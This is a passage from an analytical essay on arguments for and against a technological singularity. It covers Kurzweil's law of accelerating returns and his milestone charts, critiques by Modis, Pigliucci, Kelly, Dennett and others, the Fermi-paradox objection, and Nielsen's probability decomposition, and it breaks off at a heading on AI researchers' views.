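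The progress came from machine learning, which requires neither a complete theory of the mind nor a copy of the brain. Chalmers mentioned machine learning as a possible route, but he supported this premise with two others, brain emulation and artificial evolution. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the leading systems are not products of artificial evolution.

This also strengthens the premise that AI leads to AI+. Chalmers's main worry about that premise was that the first human-level AI might come from a method that people could not easily extend, such as emulation. Developers have repeatedly extended machine learning with more data, more computing power and better algorithms, and each time the systems have become more capable. If one of these systems reaches human level in every area, there is little reason to expect the method to stop working at that point.

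The premise that AI+ leads to AI++ has gained much less support. Progress so far shows that people can improve machines, but the proportionality thesis is about machines designing other machines. A direct test would need several generations of machines, each designed mainly by the one before, and a way to tell whether the gains were shrinking.

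## Kurzweil's case from accelerating change

Chalmers's argument is about machines that design machines, whereas Ray Kurzweil's begins with the first living cells, billions of years ago. Kurzweil thinks progress has been speeding up ever since and that the acceleration leads to a singularity. If he is right, we can forecast a singularity from history without first settling whether intelligent machines would make proportionately better ones. In a comment on *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a sceptical post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Yudkowsky complained that Kurzweil gives self-improving AI no role except to keep progress on the curve already drawn from history.

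### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, claims that every evolutionary process speeds up because the methods produced at one stage help create the next. For example, DNA gave organisms a way to record successful designs, and computers now help engineers design faster computers. Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution and expects both to progress exponentially. He adds that people invest more in a technology as it becomes more effective, so the growth rate itself rises, which he calls "double" exponential growth.

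Kurzweil explains this with a model of computing. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W and that new knowledge arrives at a rate proportional to V, so dW/dt = kW and knowledge grows exponentially. He then lets spending on computers, N, grow exponentially at rate g, so that dW/dt = kNW. If W and N both start at 1, then W = exp((k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)), which is a double exponential.

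This curve eventually outgrows any ordinary exponential, but it never reaches a mathematical singularity either. Kurzweil accepts this. He uses "singularity" to mean change so fast and profound that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history".

Kurzweil supports the model with data on 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The computing speed that $1,000 could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by about 2000. But the model assumes that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, which is doubtful if research productivity is falling.

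Kurzweil makes a bolder claim about technology in general, that its rate of progress doubles every decade. He therefore expects the twenty-first century to bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. We get about this total if we apply the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. The first decade then brings 20 years of progress, the second 40, and so on up to 10,240 in the last, for a total of 20,460. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is about 14,800.

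The meaning of a "year of progress" is much less clear. We can measure a processor's speed, but in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* (2011), the philosopher and former biologist Massimo Pigliucci doubts that anyone can measure technological change as a whole on one consistent scale.

### Six epochs and two dates

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each with its own way of storing and processing information. Atoms came first, then DNA, then brains, then human technology. In the fifth epoch, which he expects to begin with the singularity, human intelligence merges with its technology. In the sixth, the universe "wakes up", as intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter and energy to compute.

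Kurzweil expects this spread to happen at close to the speed of light, and perhaps faster if physics allows it. Pigliucci objects that travelling faster than light would violate a law of nature. Without faster-than-light travel, the sixth epoch could cover only a small part of the universe, because space is expanding so fast that even light leaving Earth today will never reach most of the galaxies we can see.

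*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that Kurzweil has repeatedly said that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He reaffirmed both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

Kurzweil based his date for the singularity, 2045, on a projection of computing power in his 2005 book. He estimated that a brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second, so 10 billion brains would perform 10^26. He projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent $1 trillion a year on computers, each year's new machines would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains. He thought this large enough to count as a singularity. If he had set the threshold at a thousand times, the same projections would have given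 a date up to two decades earlier.

Kurzweil acknowledges that computing power alone does not produce intelligence. He expected the necessary software to come mainly from reverse engineering the brain, with the help of scanners the size of blood cells that would travel through its capillaries by 2030.

### The chart of milestones

The best-known evidence for the law is a chart titled "Countdown to Singularity". It plots important events in the history of life and technology, with the time since each event on one axis and the time until the next event on the other. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the time by ten. The events fall close to a straight line, with the gaps between them shrinking from billions of years for early events to a few years for recent ones.

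Critics object that Kurzweil chose events that fit the trend. Pigliucci calls the milestones "an arbitrary assemblage". World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil's exponential mythology* (2009) asks why a chart with stone tools and personal computers leaves out aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and spaceflight. The biologist PZ Myers pointed out that someone could chart the ancestry of cows in the same way, marking the first mammals, hoofed mammals, ruminants and cattle, and evolution would seem to speed up as it approached the cow. The apparent acceleration comes from following one lineage in more and more detail.

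Kurzweil answered with a second chart, which combined 15 lists of key events compiled by other people, including lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The result was again close to a straight line.

This is a reasonable way to test for personal bias, but the lists were less independent than they seemed. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had collected them for two of his articles. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis explains that he had 14 lists. He had guessed one himself, and he had added the dates to another, which the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer had sent him undated. The other twelve lists had influenced him both times. One source was a biology professor's class assignment on the internet. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period from the Big Bang to the internet with its own dates. Kurzweil's fifteenth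 list, taken from Modis's second article, was an average of 13 of the others.

Even 15 independent lists could share a bias. People know more about recent events and find them more important, so anyone's list of great events will tend to become denser toward the present. Averaging the lists removes individual authors' quirks but not this shared bias.

Pigliucci also denies that biological evolution has been accelerating in any scientifically sensible way. Kurzweil replies, in effect, that the first steps of life took billions of years, the body plans of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands. But the origin of one species of ape is a much smaller change than the origin of cells, so it's not surprising that it took less time. Kurzweil has a stronger case with human technology, which has clearly changed faster in the last two centuries than it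 did 5,000 years ago.

### Why the chart always points to now

The technology writer Kevin Kelly raised a different problem in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, first published in 2006. He argues that whenever someone draws a chart like this, the singularity seems about to happen. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, he could have concluded that the singularity was arriving then.

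The 28 averaged milestones that Modis reprints in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) show why. Between the origin of life, 4 billion years ago, and the internet, each milestone is on average a little less than half as old as the one before. Repeated halving makes the curve hyperbolic, and its singularity falls on the date from which we count the ages. Here are the most recent eight milestones, with their ages as seen from 2000 and from 1800:

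| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years before 1800 | Years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 4,707 | 2,470 |
| Greek democracy, the Buddha | 2,437 | 2,237 | 997 |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 1,240 | 901 |
| Renaissance, printing | 539 | 339 | 316 |
| Industrial revolution | 223 | 23 | 123 |
| Modern physics, radio, cars | 100 | – | 50 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 50 | – | 45 |
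| Internet, human genome | 5 | – | – |

The ages shrink toward zero on a chart drawn in 1800, just as they do on one drawn in 2000. Franklin would have had good evidence of acceleration, but if he had used his chart to date a singularity, he would have been wrong by centuries. But the gaps in the last column do get shorter, no matter when we draw the chart. If the milestones are equally important, history has accelerated. Kelly's argument shows that we can't use the chart to predict when a singularity will happen.

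Kevin Drum (2005), in the *Washington Monthly*, illustrated the problem by extending Kurzweil's line to 2005. The original chart stopped about thirty years earlier. The extended line implied that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called this extension "utterly invalid", because nobody can extend a straight line into the future when the time axis is logarithmic. He is right, since the present is infinitely far along such an axis. He added that the charts were meant only to show that change had accelerated. This is a large concession, because if the milestone chart cannot be extended, it does not support 2045 or any other date, and the forecast has to rest on trends in computing and other specific technologies.

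### Knees and ceilings

Kurzweil often says that we are near the "knee" of an exponential curve. In *Reinventing humanity*, he writes that growth is barely noticeable before this point and explosive after it. Modis objects that exponentials have no knees because they grow at a constant percentage rate. The place where the curve seems to turn upward depends on the scale of the graph. He draws one exponential at four scales, and the apparent knee moves from year 70 to year 7.

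Kurzweil conceded to Kelly that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, but replied that its effects differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 computers, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the same eightfold growth, from 10 million to 80 million, changed the world. This is a fair reply, but it makes the knee of the curve the point at which people start to notice the trend, rather than a change in the curve itself.

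Modis's main objection is that exponential growth in nature always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. Rabbits in a fenced field, for example, multiply quickly at first and then more slowly as the grass runs out.

Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but he thinks a new technology takes over when the old one nears its limit. Computing has had five such technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. He argues that the S-curves together form a continuing exponential.

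In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) replies that a chain of S-curves usually forms a larger S-curve, which has its own ceiling. Italy's railways, for example, spread in three waves and then stopped spreading. Kurzweil accepts that there is a final ceiling, but he thinks matter and energy can support so much computation that we won't approach it in this century.

So the two men disagree about how high the ceiling is. Modis tried to estimate it from past cases. He looked at American oil production, world population and the number of transistors on a chip, and judged when people would first have called the growth explosive. Each quantity was then between 7% and 13% of its ceiling. If Kurzweil is right that we are now at the knee, Modis concludes, the trends behind the singularity have at most about a fourteenfold increase left.

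This argument is weak. It rests on three examples, and Modis himself chose where to put each knee, after saying that exponentials have no knees. There is also no reason why computers should stop at the same multiple as oil wells.

Modis's own forecasts show the risk of predicting limits too early. He wrote in 2012 that internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72% of the population, and that outside the United States and the European Union it would level off at 33% within ten years. By the early 2020s, more than 90% of Americans and about two-thirds of all people were online. He also expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow by less than a factor of eight. The largest chips then had about 3 billion, which implied a limit of about 25 billion, but an Nvidia H100 processor from 2022 has 80 billion.

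Past data cannot settle this dispute, since the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, a paper in the *Journal of Big History*, finds that billions of years of growing complexity fit remarkably well to a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity around 2027. But the paper finds no reason to expect a huge acceleration at that point, and suggests that change may slow down instead. To tell which will happen, we need to know what limits the growth.

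### How the forecasts have done

Kurzweil has published many predictions with specific dates. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he rated his own predictions 86% accurate in 2010, while some independent estimates were much lower.

The scores differ so much partly because the forecasts are open to interpretation. For example, Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010, embedded in clothing and surroundings, and would write images directly onto people's retinas. Taken literally, this was wrong. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, the science journalist John Rennie considers a looser reading, that digital devices would become smaller, smarter and more popular. That came true, but it was not much of a prediction. Rennie thinks most of Kurzweil's forecasts have so many loopholes that they are almost impossible to refute.

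The 2001 essay contains some forecasts that are easier to check:

| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second | 2010 | About three years late |
| Life expectancy rises by more than a year every year | About 2011 | Wrong: in the United States it rose by about two months a year |
| Computers read documents and understand them | 2010s | Roughly right, a few years late |
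| $1,000 buys 2 × 10^16 calculations per second | 2023 | Missed by at least a factor of ten |

Kurzweil's forecasts about computers were much better than his forecast about human bodies, but even his errors about computing count against the law of accelerating returns. In 2001 he put the doubling time for computing at one year and expected it to keep shrinking. Computing has become far cheaper since then, but the doubling time has grown longer. Growth has remained exponential, without the extra acceleration that would make it double exponential.

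His general claim about progress is less convincing. In *Reinventing humanity*, he estimates that progress in the twentieth century equalled about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and that the world would make as much again by 2014. If so, the first fourteen years of this century changed technology as much as the previous hundred, which had brought aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. Smartphones and social media were important, but it is hard to believe that they and the other inventions of those years matched those advances.

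In 2021, Modis tested the acceleration by comparing two curves that he had fitted to his 28 milestones twenty years earlier. The exponential curve predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the S-curve predicted the next ones in 2033 and 2078. Modis found that none of the exponential curve's five milestones had appeared, since nothing in those years compared with the internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

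Modis (2025) has since added AI to his count in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, as a milestone comparable in importance to the internet. He dates it to 2023, fourteen years later than the exponential curve predicted and ten years earlier than the S-curve predicted. The exponential still does worse, because it predicted at least five milestones by 2023 and the S-curve predicted none. But the test depends heavily on one person's judgment about what counts as a milestone.

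In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), Modis expects AI to have more impact than the internet, the next milestone to arrive around 2050, and later ones to bring less and less change. He treats all milestones as equally important and calculates the complexity that each one adds from the time until the next, so a shorter wait means a greater impact. The internet's milestone preceded AI's by 28 years, so his forecast that AI will have more impact means only that he expects the next milestone slightly less than 28 years after AI's. If the next milestone came in 2030, his method would make AI's impact four times as great as the internet's, and his claim that we are near the peak would probably be wrong.

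Kurzweil's most important forecast, human-level AI by 2029, looks much more likely in late 2026 than it did when he made it. Aaronson guessed in 2008 that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises. AI systems now complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person days. With three years left, they could plausibly match people at most work done on a computer. "Everything that any human being can do" is a higher standard because it includes physical work such as nursing a patient and repairing a roof, and robots are still far from meeting it.

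If the forecast comes true, Kurzweil will deserve credit, but his law will not fully explain why. He was right that cheap computing would matter more than most researchers believed, but wrong to expect the software to come from scanning brains. Yudkowsky told Aaronson that the timing of AI depended on research breakthroughs, which Moore's law could not predict, and that not knowing how to build AI was not evidence that it was far away. Both points apply to Kurzweil's date as well as Aaronson's, though Aaronson's now looks much less accurate.

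### The silent sky

Pigliucci ends his critique with what he thinks may be "a knock down argument" against the singularity. He sees no particular reason why the universe should begin to wake up on Earth, so he asks why a singularity somewhere else hasn't already woken it. He compares this to the Fermi paradox, which goes back to a lunch in 1950. When colleagues said that the galaxy must be full of intelligent life, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where it was.

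The distances are not large enough to explain the silence. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across and more than 10 billion years old. At 1% of the speed of light, a civilisation could cross it in 10 million years. Even if stops made the journey ten times as long, there would have been time for a hundred crossings. At close to the speed of light, as Kurzweil expects, one crossing would take little more than 100,000 years.

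Kurzweil had made almost the same argument ten years earlier, in his 2001 essay, but drawn the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that a civilisation needs only a few centuries to get from its first computers to expansion at nearly the speed of light. If there were millions of civilisations, some would be millions of years ahead of us, and we would have noticed them. We have not noticed any, so he concluded that there are probably no others and that "we are in the lead".

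Pigliucci and Kurzweil both recognise that three claims cannot all be true: many civilisations arose before ours, such civilisations usually have a singularity and then fill the space around them, and we see no sign of any. Pigliucci rejects the claim about singularities, and Kurzweil rejects the claim that there were many civilisations. Suppose that N civilisations arose early enough to reach us and that each had a probability p of filling the galaxy. The chance that none did is (1 − p)^N. If N is 1,000 and p is 1%, this is about 1 in 23,000, so it would be very surprising to see no sign of them. If N is 10 and p is still 1%, the chance is about 90%, and if N is zero, it is 100% whatever p is.

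Intelligent life may well be that rare. As Shulman and Bostrom pointed out, we can infer little about how often it arises from the fact that it arose here. Pigliucci himself says that the Fermi paradox is not a conclusive argument against intelligent aliens. But if there are no aliens, there are no alien singularities either, so his argument can't be conclusive.

We may also be early. Some civilisation has to be first, and it will see an empty sky. An empty sky is also unsurprising because, if an earlier civilisation had turned all the matter in our galaxy into computers, humans would never have evolved to look for it. We wouldn't get much warning from other galaxies either. If a civilisation a million light years away expanded toward us at 99% of the speed of light, its first light would reach us only about 10,000 years before it did. Most observers would see nothing, because that is a very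 short time in the history of a planet.

Or perhaps advanced civilisations do not expand. They might destroy themselves, lose interest in growth, or prefer to stay where communication is fast. Kurzweil finds it odd that millions of civilisations would all make the same choice. This is a good objection, because a single exception could fill the galaxy, but it is weaker if there were only a handful of civilisations.

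An intelligence explosion is much less vulnerable to the argument than Kurzweil's sixth epoch. The sixth epoch, the awakening of the universe, requires expansion, so an empty sky is direct evidence that it has not happened near us. An intelligence explosion could happen on a thousand planets without our seeing it, if the machines stayed at home. The silence still counts for something, since superintelligent machines could presumably travel and some might want to. But to use it against an intelligence explosion, Pigliucci would need an extra premise about what such machines want.

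Readers of Pigliucci's post told him that he had refuted only Kurzweil's version of the singularity. He answered that Chalmers cites Kurzweil often, and that he could not see how an intelligence explosion could happen without accelerating change. An explosion would involve acceleration once it began, but it doesn't require that change was accelerating beforehand, let alone since the origin of life. A machine able to design its own successor could start an explosion after a century of slow progress.

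## The charge that the singularity is nonsense or a matter of faith

Many naturalists reject the singularity before considering arguments about growth trends or the lack of evidence of alien civilizations. Some say the claim has no clear meaning, some that it is absurd, and some that people believe it on faith. The charge of faith is the most awkward for a naturalist, who is supposed to treat the sciences as the best guide to what exists.

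### Whether anything definite could explode

Pigliucci complained that Chalmers left his terms undefined, but he was responding to a talk, and Chalmers's paper does define them. Pigliucci's post for the IEET also raises a harder problem, which is how to measure intelligence well enough to tell AI from AI+. When he and others in the audience asked about this, Chalmers answered that his argument needed only some quantity, G, which a mathematical function would connect to a set of cognitive capacities. Pigliucci thought this explained nothing, since Chalmers specified neither the function nor the capacities.

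Intelligence may not be a single quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argues that any way of reducing this ability to one number is arbitrary. A chess program, a surgeon and a crow are good at different things, so how we rank them depends on how much weight we give each skill.

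Chalmers's argument works without the number because it requires only a capacity that amplifies itself and correlates with other capacities. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers this a clever way to avoid defining intelligence. Suppose the capacity is skill at designing AI systems. We can measure that skill without a theory of intelligence, for example by testing the systems each designer produces on a fixed set of tasks. If designers keep producing better designers, the skill is growing, whether or not we call it intelligence.

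The correlation is the weak point in this reply. People who are good at one intellectual task tend to be good at others, but machines need not be. A machine could become superb at designing its successors and remain poor at biology or politics. So a defender still has to show that the growing capacity would improve others too. Today's AI systems partly support this, because the same system can write programs, prove theorems and hold a conversation.

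Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who long argued that minds are wholly physical, objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least measure something humans care about, so an explosion in that would still matter enormously. That seems right, though it leaves open which measure to use.

Hutter, an AI researcher who thinks a singularity likely, finds the idea less clear than most believers do. He imagines a society of minds running as software. If engineers speed up the minds and their simulated world equally, the only change the minds notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside see the society accelerate until they can no longer follow it. Eventually its messages may look like random noise to them, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. Neither group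 has seen intelligence rise, so Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened at all.

If engineers speed up only the minds, the minds have longer to think between events, so they should make better decisions, but they receive less new information for each hour of thought. Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the AI researcher Toby Walsh argues, much as Vinge did, that a dog's mind run at high speed would never beat a decent human at chess.

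Chalmers agrees that speed is hard to separate from intelligence. But he expects minds inside an explosion to notice it, because some processes around them would not speed up, and because better algorithms would change how they think as well as how fast.

Whether growth counts as explosive can also depend on the scale. Hutter's example is chess, in which a perfect strategy exists. If perfect play scores 1 and a program's score, I, rises steadily toward it, there is no explosion. But if the same program is measured by 1/(1 − I), a score of 0.5 becomes 2, 0.9 becomes 10, and 0.999 becomes 1,000, and the result grows without limit as play approaches perfection. Hutter thinks the first scale is more sensible for chess, which means that no real explosion takes place.

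Hutter has the same worry about intelligence in general. His formal measure averages an agent's performance over every environment it might face, and it also runs from zero to one. Intelligence on this measure has a ceiling, which is the score of an ideal agent called AIXI that no computer can fully implement. Hutter doubts that humans are close to this ceiling, but says he cannot rule it out.

One way around these problems is to define an explosion by its effects. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, respondents judged the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research and development would speed up technological progress, including in AI. According to this argument, the feedback could make progress more than ten times as fast within five years. This claim doesn't mention intelligence. Pigliucci said about Kurzweil that nobody has a single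 scale for technological progress. Even without one, a tenfold acceleration in many separate fields, such as battery design and drug discovery, would be hard to miss.

A sceptic can also accept the definition and dispute the claim. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Walsh assumes that we can measure and compare intelligence, then argues that it may not grow explosively. This is the better strategy, because an imprecise concept can still describe real events. Species go extinct, for example, even though biologists disagree about how to define a species.

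### What stands behind "preposterous"

In 2017 Dennett called "the whole singularity stuff" preposterous, but he didn't mean that it was impossible. In a debate published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman 2019), he told Chalmers that he disagreed with almost nothing Chalmers had said. Dennett argued that humans are "robots made of robots made of robots", so someone could in principle make a conscious mind out of other materials, with no secret ingredients, but he didn't think anyone would. He compared it to a bridge across the Atlantic, which is possible to build but which nobody will build because it would cost too much and be foolish. He thought that we already have plenty of conscious agents and that we need machines to be "smart tools", not artificial colleagues.

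The comparison with a bridge is not very convincing, because nobody is trying to build such a bridge, while several rich companies are competing to build machines that can do what people do. In the debate, Chalmers argued that the incentives to take people out of the loop would be too strong to resist. Car software first showed drivers a route, and then Tesla added a button that let the car follow it. He expected armies and financial firms to make the same choice for speed. AI agents now carry out long tasks without supervision, so developers have gone beyond the kind of tools Dennett had in mind. Dennett's prediction about conscious machines may still be right, since nobody knows whether these agents are conscious, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require consciousness.

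Dennett mainly complained that the singularity distracts people from a nearer danger. In his essay *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), he worries that people will give "basically clueless machines" authority far beyond their competence. Each step makes sense at the time, because a doctor who overrules a more reliable diagnostic program, for example, invites a lawsuit. New Hampshire Public Radio (2017) reports the same view, that we will depend too much on machines but they will not come to rule over us. In The Spectator's *Daniel Dennett's last interview* (2024), he answers the idea of an AI taking over the world with "Yawn!" and turns to the danger of counterfeit people, such as a fake Dennett on a video call.

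These worries were sensible, but they are not reasons to think a singularity won't happen. Chalmers had already pointed out that a topic can be important even if another is more important. He wrote that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. What Dennett worried about may even make a singularity more likely. People who hand over medicine and navigation to machines, each time for a good local reason, could hand over AI research in the same way.

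The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming singularity. One of his two arguments is that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it will arrive. The domed cities and jet-pack commuting that people imagined in his childhood never did. This is true, but it only removes a bad reason for belief. People also pictured moon landings and video calls before they existed, so we can learn little about any particular vision from a list of failed ones.

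Pinker also argues that processing power is not "pixie dust" that solves every problem. He was right that fast computers need suitable software. But researchers have since found that fairly general learning methods improve a great deal with more computing power and data, so processing power has turned out to matter more than his remark suggests. Pinker does not object in principle to intelligent machines. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he calls AI an "existence proof" of one of the great ideas in human history, that knowledge and reason do not depend on an immaterial soul.

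The science journalist John Horgan is ruder, calling believers a "cult" in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. He also disputes Kurzweil's claim that the brain is much simpler than it looks because its design fits into a genome of about 50 million bytes when compressed. Horgan answers that neuroscientists and geneticists keep finding more complexity. Ten years after the first draft of the human genome, medicine had gained little from it, and several new cancer drugs and attempts to treat Alzheimer's disease had failed.

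Medicine has done somewhat better since then. Doctors can now treat sickle cell disease by editing patients' genes, and two drugs modestly slow Alzheimer's. But nobody has reverse-engineered the brain or come close to abolishing ageing, so Horgan's argument still counts against Kurzweil's forecasts about biology. It is a much weaker objection to an intelligence explosion, because AI developers did not need to understand the brain to build today's systems.

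Some dismissals contain even less argument. First Things' *Singularity Watch* (2008) quotes a journalist at IEEE Spectrum who asks why anyone should question Kurzweil's claim that some people alive today will live indefinitely, and answers, "Because we all know it's wrong." He adds that we can sense this from the extrapolations. He may well be right about immortality, but a sense of absurdity doesn't reliably predict what computers will do. In 2008, the idea that a company could publish hundreds of mathematical papers by an AI in a single day would have seemed absurd, but OpenAI did so in October 2026.

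### Carrier's divided verdict

Richard Carrier, the historian and defender of naturalism, dismisses the singularity but accepts much of the idea. When someone asked him about it in connection with his 2009 essay *Are We Doomed?*, he agreed that it was often "muddled nonsense". But he expected machines to outthink humans within fifty to a hundred years, and by then to be designing better versions of themselves than people ever could. He also expected technological progress to keep accelerating.

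Carrier rejected the idea that this would be remarkable. In his view, Moore's law and similar models already predict the acceleration, and AI is simply how it will continue, so the event doesn't deserve "such a pretentious name". He gave several reasons to expect an end point. Quantum mechanics sets limits to computing that no technology can overcome. Cost sets another limit, which is why nobody has built a computer the size of the moon. He also thought history showed that people ten times smarter than he is do not produce more revolutionary science.

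The first two points show that there is a limit, but not that it is anywhere near human intelligence. The reason nobody builds a moon-sized computer is that it is much cheaper to get the same performance by making components smaller. The point about smart people is more interesting, because if extra intelligence brings little extra discovery, that would count against the proportionality thesis. But "ten times smarter" has no clear meaning for people, since IQ scores only rank them against one another. The differences in intelligence between people are also tiny compared with the difference between a person and a mouse.

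Carrier's position is also hard to sustain. If machines become better than people at designing machines, there is no obvious reason for progress to stay at the pace human engineers set. He would need to argue that the work gets harder as fast as the machines get better, which may be true but doesn't follow from Moore's law.

The economist Robin Hanson similarly complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant. He thought humanity would reach superintelligence eventually anyway, because IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade and culture keeps developing. Chalmers answered that Hanson had ignored the timing. At that rate, people would gain only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a human.

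### Faith, proof and probability

Critics often compare the singularity with religion. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan compares Yudkowsky's beliefs with those of the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, and finds both preposterous. For a naturalist, an important difference is that a resurrection would break the laws of nature, while an intelligence explosion, as far as anyone knows, would not. But a belief can be consistent with those laws and still have no evidence.

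Bringsjord and Bringsjord, in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, turn the comparison into an argument. Unlike the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who charges believers with supernaturalism, they object to the grounds of the belief and not to its content. They consider propositions about things that are both momentous and unseen, and distinguish three views of when a person may believe one:

- Rationalists require a proof or another deductive argument.
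- Empiricists require direct perception of the thing or event itself.
- Fideists hold that one ought to believe without evidence, or even against it.

They apply this to the claim that the singularity will happen within about a century. They claim to demolish the abstract arguments for it, so belief in it would fail the rationalist standard. Nobody has perceived a singularity, and they think what people do perceive is evidence against one, because a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to communicate in ordinary language. They conclude that believers are fideists and that science has no place for them.

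This classification leaves out most of the reasons people have for beliefs about the future. Seismologists expect a large earthquake in California within a century. They can't prove or perceive this, but they infer it from past earthquakes and the strain building up along the faults, which isn't faith. Bringsjord and Bringsjord mention moderate and weak versions of each standard, and an inference of this kind might satisfy one of them. If so, we can't call believers in the singularity fideists until we have examined how good their evidence is.

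The comparison with toddlers has also reversed since they made it. Chatbots now use language far better than any toddler, so by the empiricist standard, direct experience has begun to favour the claim that machines can match people. AI systems still fail at some tasks that people find easy. But *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that such errors alone do not show a lack of general intelligence, just as a high IQ test score does not show that a machine has broad abilities.

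Kelly, the technology writer who criticised Kurzweil's chart, makes the charge more specific. On The Technium, he lists five assumptions behind the belief that superhuman AI will arrive soon, and says that there was no evidence for any of them:

1. AI is already overtaking human intelligence, and doing so exponentially.
2. Its makers will give it general abilities comparable to ours.
3. Silicon can support intelligence of the human kind.
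4. There is no ceiling on how intelligent something can become.
5. A superintelligence produced by an explosion could solve most of our problems.

There is now considerable evidence for the first three assumptions, although people still argue about how general today's systems are. There is no evidence for intelligence without limit, but Chalmers doesn't need it, because a limit far above the human level would be enough for his conclusion. The last assumption is about what a superintelligence would do for us, and a singularity could happen even if the superintelligence solved none of our problems.

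Nobody has to choose between certainty and disbelief. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, a blog post from 2011, divides the claim into three steps. In step A, people build a computer with at least human intelligence within 100 years. In step B, such computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence. In step C, this transforms the world beyond recognition. Since C requires B and B requires A, the probability of the whole is the product of three numbers:

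p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B)

Nielsen asks which values a person could hold without claiming to know more than anyone does, rather than arguing for particular ones. To give A a probability of 1%, for example, you would need a deep insight into human thought that nobody has, and 99% would be overconfident too. He cites a 1960 experiment in which people who were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. The table shows the ends of his ranges, with two illustrative people added between them.

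| | A | B given A | C given B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen's lowest reasonable values | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Nielsen's lowest moderate values | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.012 |
| A sceptic | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| An enthusiast | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.44 |
| Nielsen's highest moderate values | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| Nielsen's highest reasonable values | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |

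The enthusiast's answer is about 18 times the sceptic's, mostly because they differ by a factor of 7 on step B, whether machines would keep improving themselves. They differ by a factor of less than 2 on each of the other steps. If recent progress in AI leads both to give step A a probability of 0.95, the sceptic's total rises from 2.5% to almost 5%, and the enthusiast's from 44% to 47%. They still disagree by a factor of about 10, because progress by human researchers is only weak evidence about step B.

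One of Nielsen's readers pointed out that the method's result depends on how many steps we choose. If we divided the claim into ten steps and allowed each a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, the product could be anything from one in ten billion to 35%. Nielsen correctly answered that dividing a step does not change its true probability, but dividing it does change the calculated result if we give every step the same wide range. His lower limit of 0.2% therefore depends partly on his choice of three steps, and we shouldn't rely on it much.

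Another reader objected that this method would give any claim we know little about a non-negligible probability, even a teapot in space. Nielsen replied that we know a lot about teapots. One could be orbiting Saturn only if it had travelled on one of the few missions there, and the engineers would have noticed the extra weight. Knowledge like this can justify a very low probability. A sceptic who puts the singularity at one in a million needs to know something about self-improving machines that rules them out almost as firmly.

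### What AI researchers think

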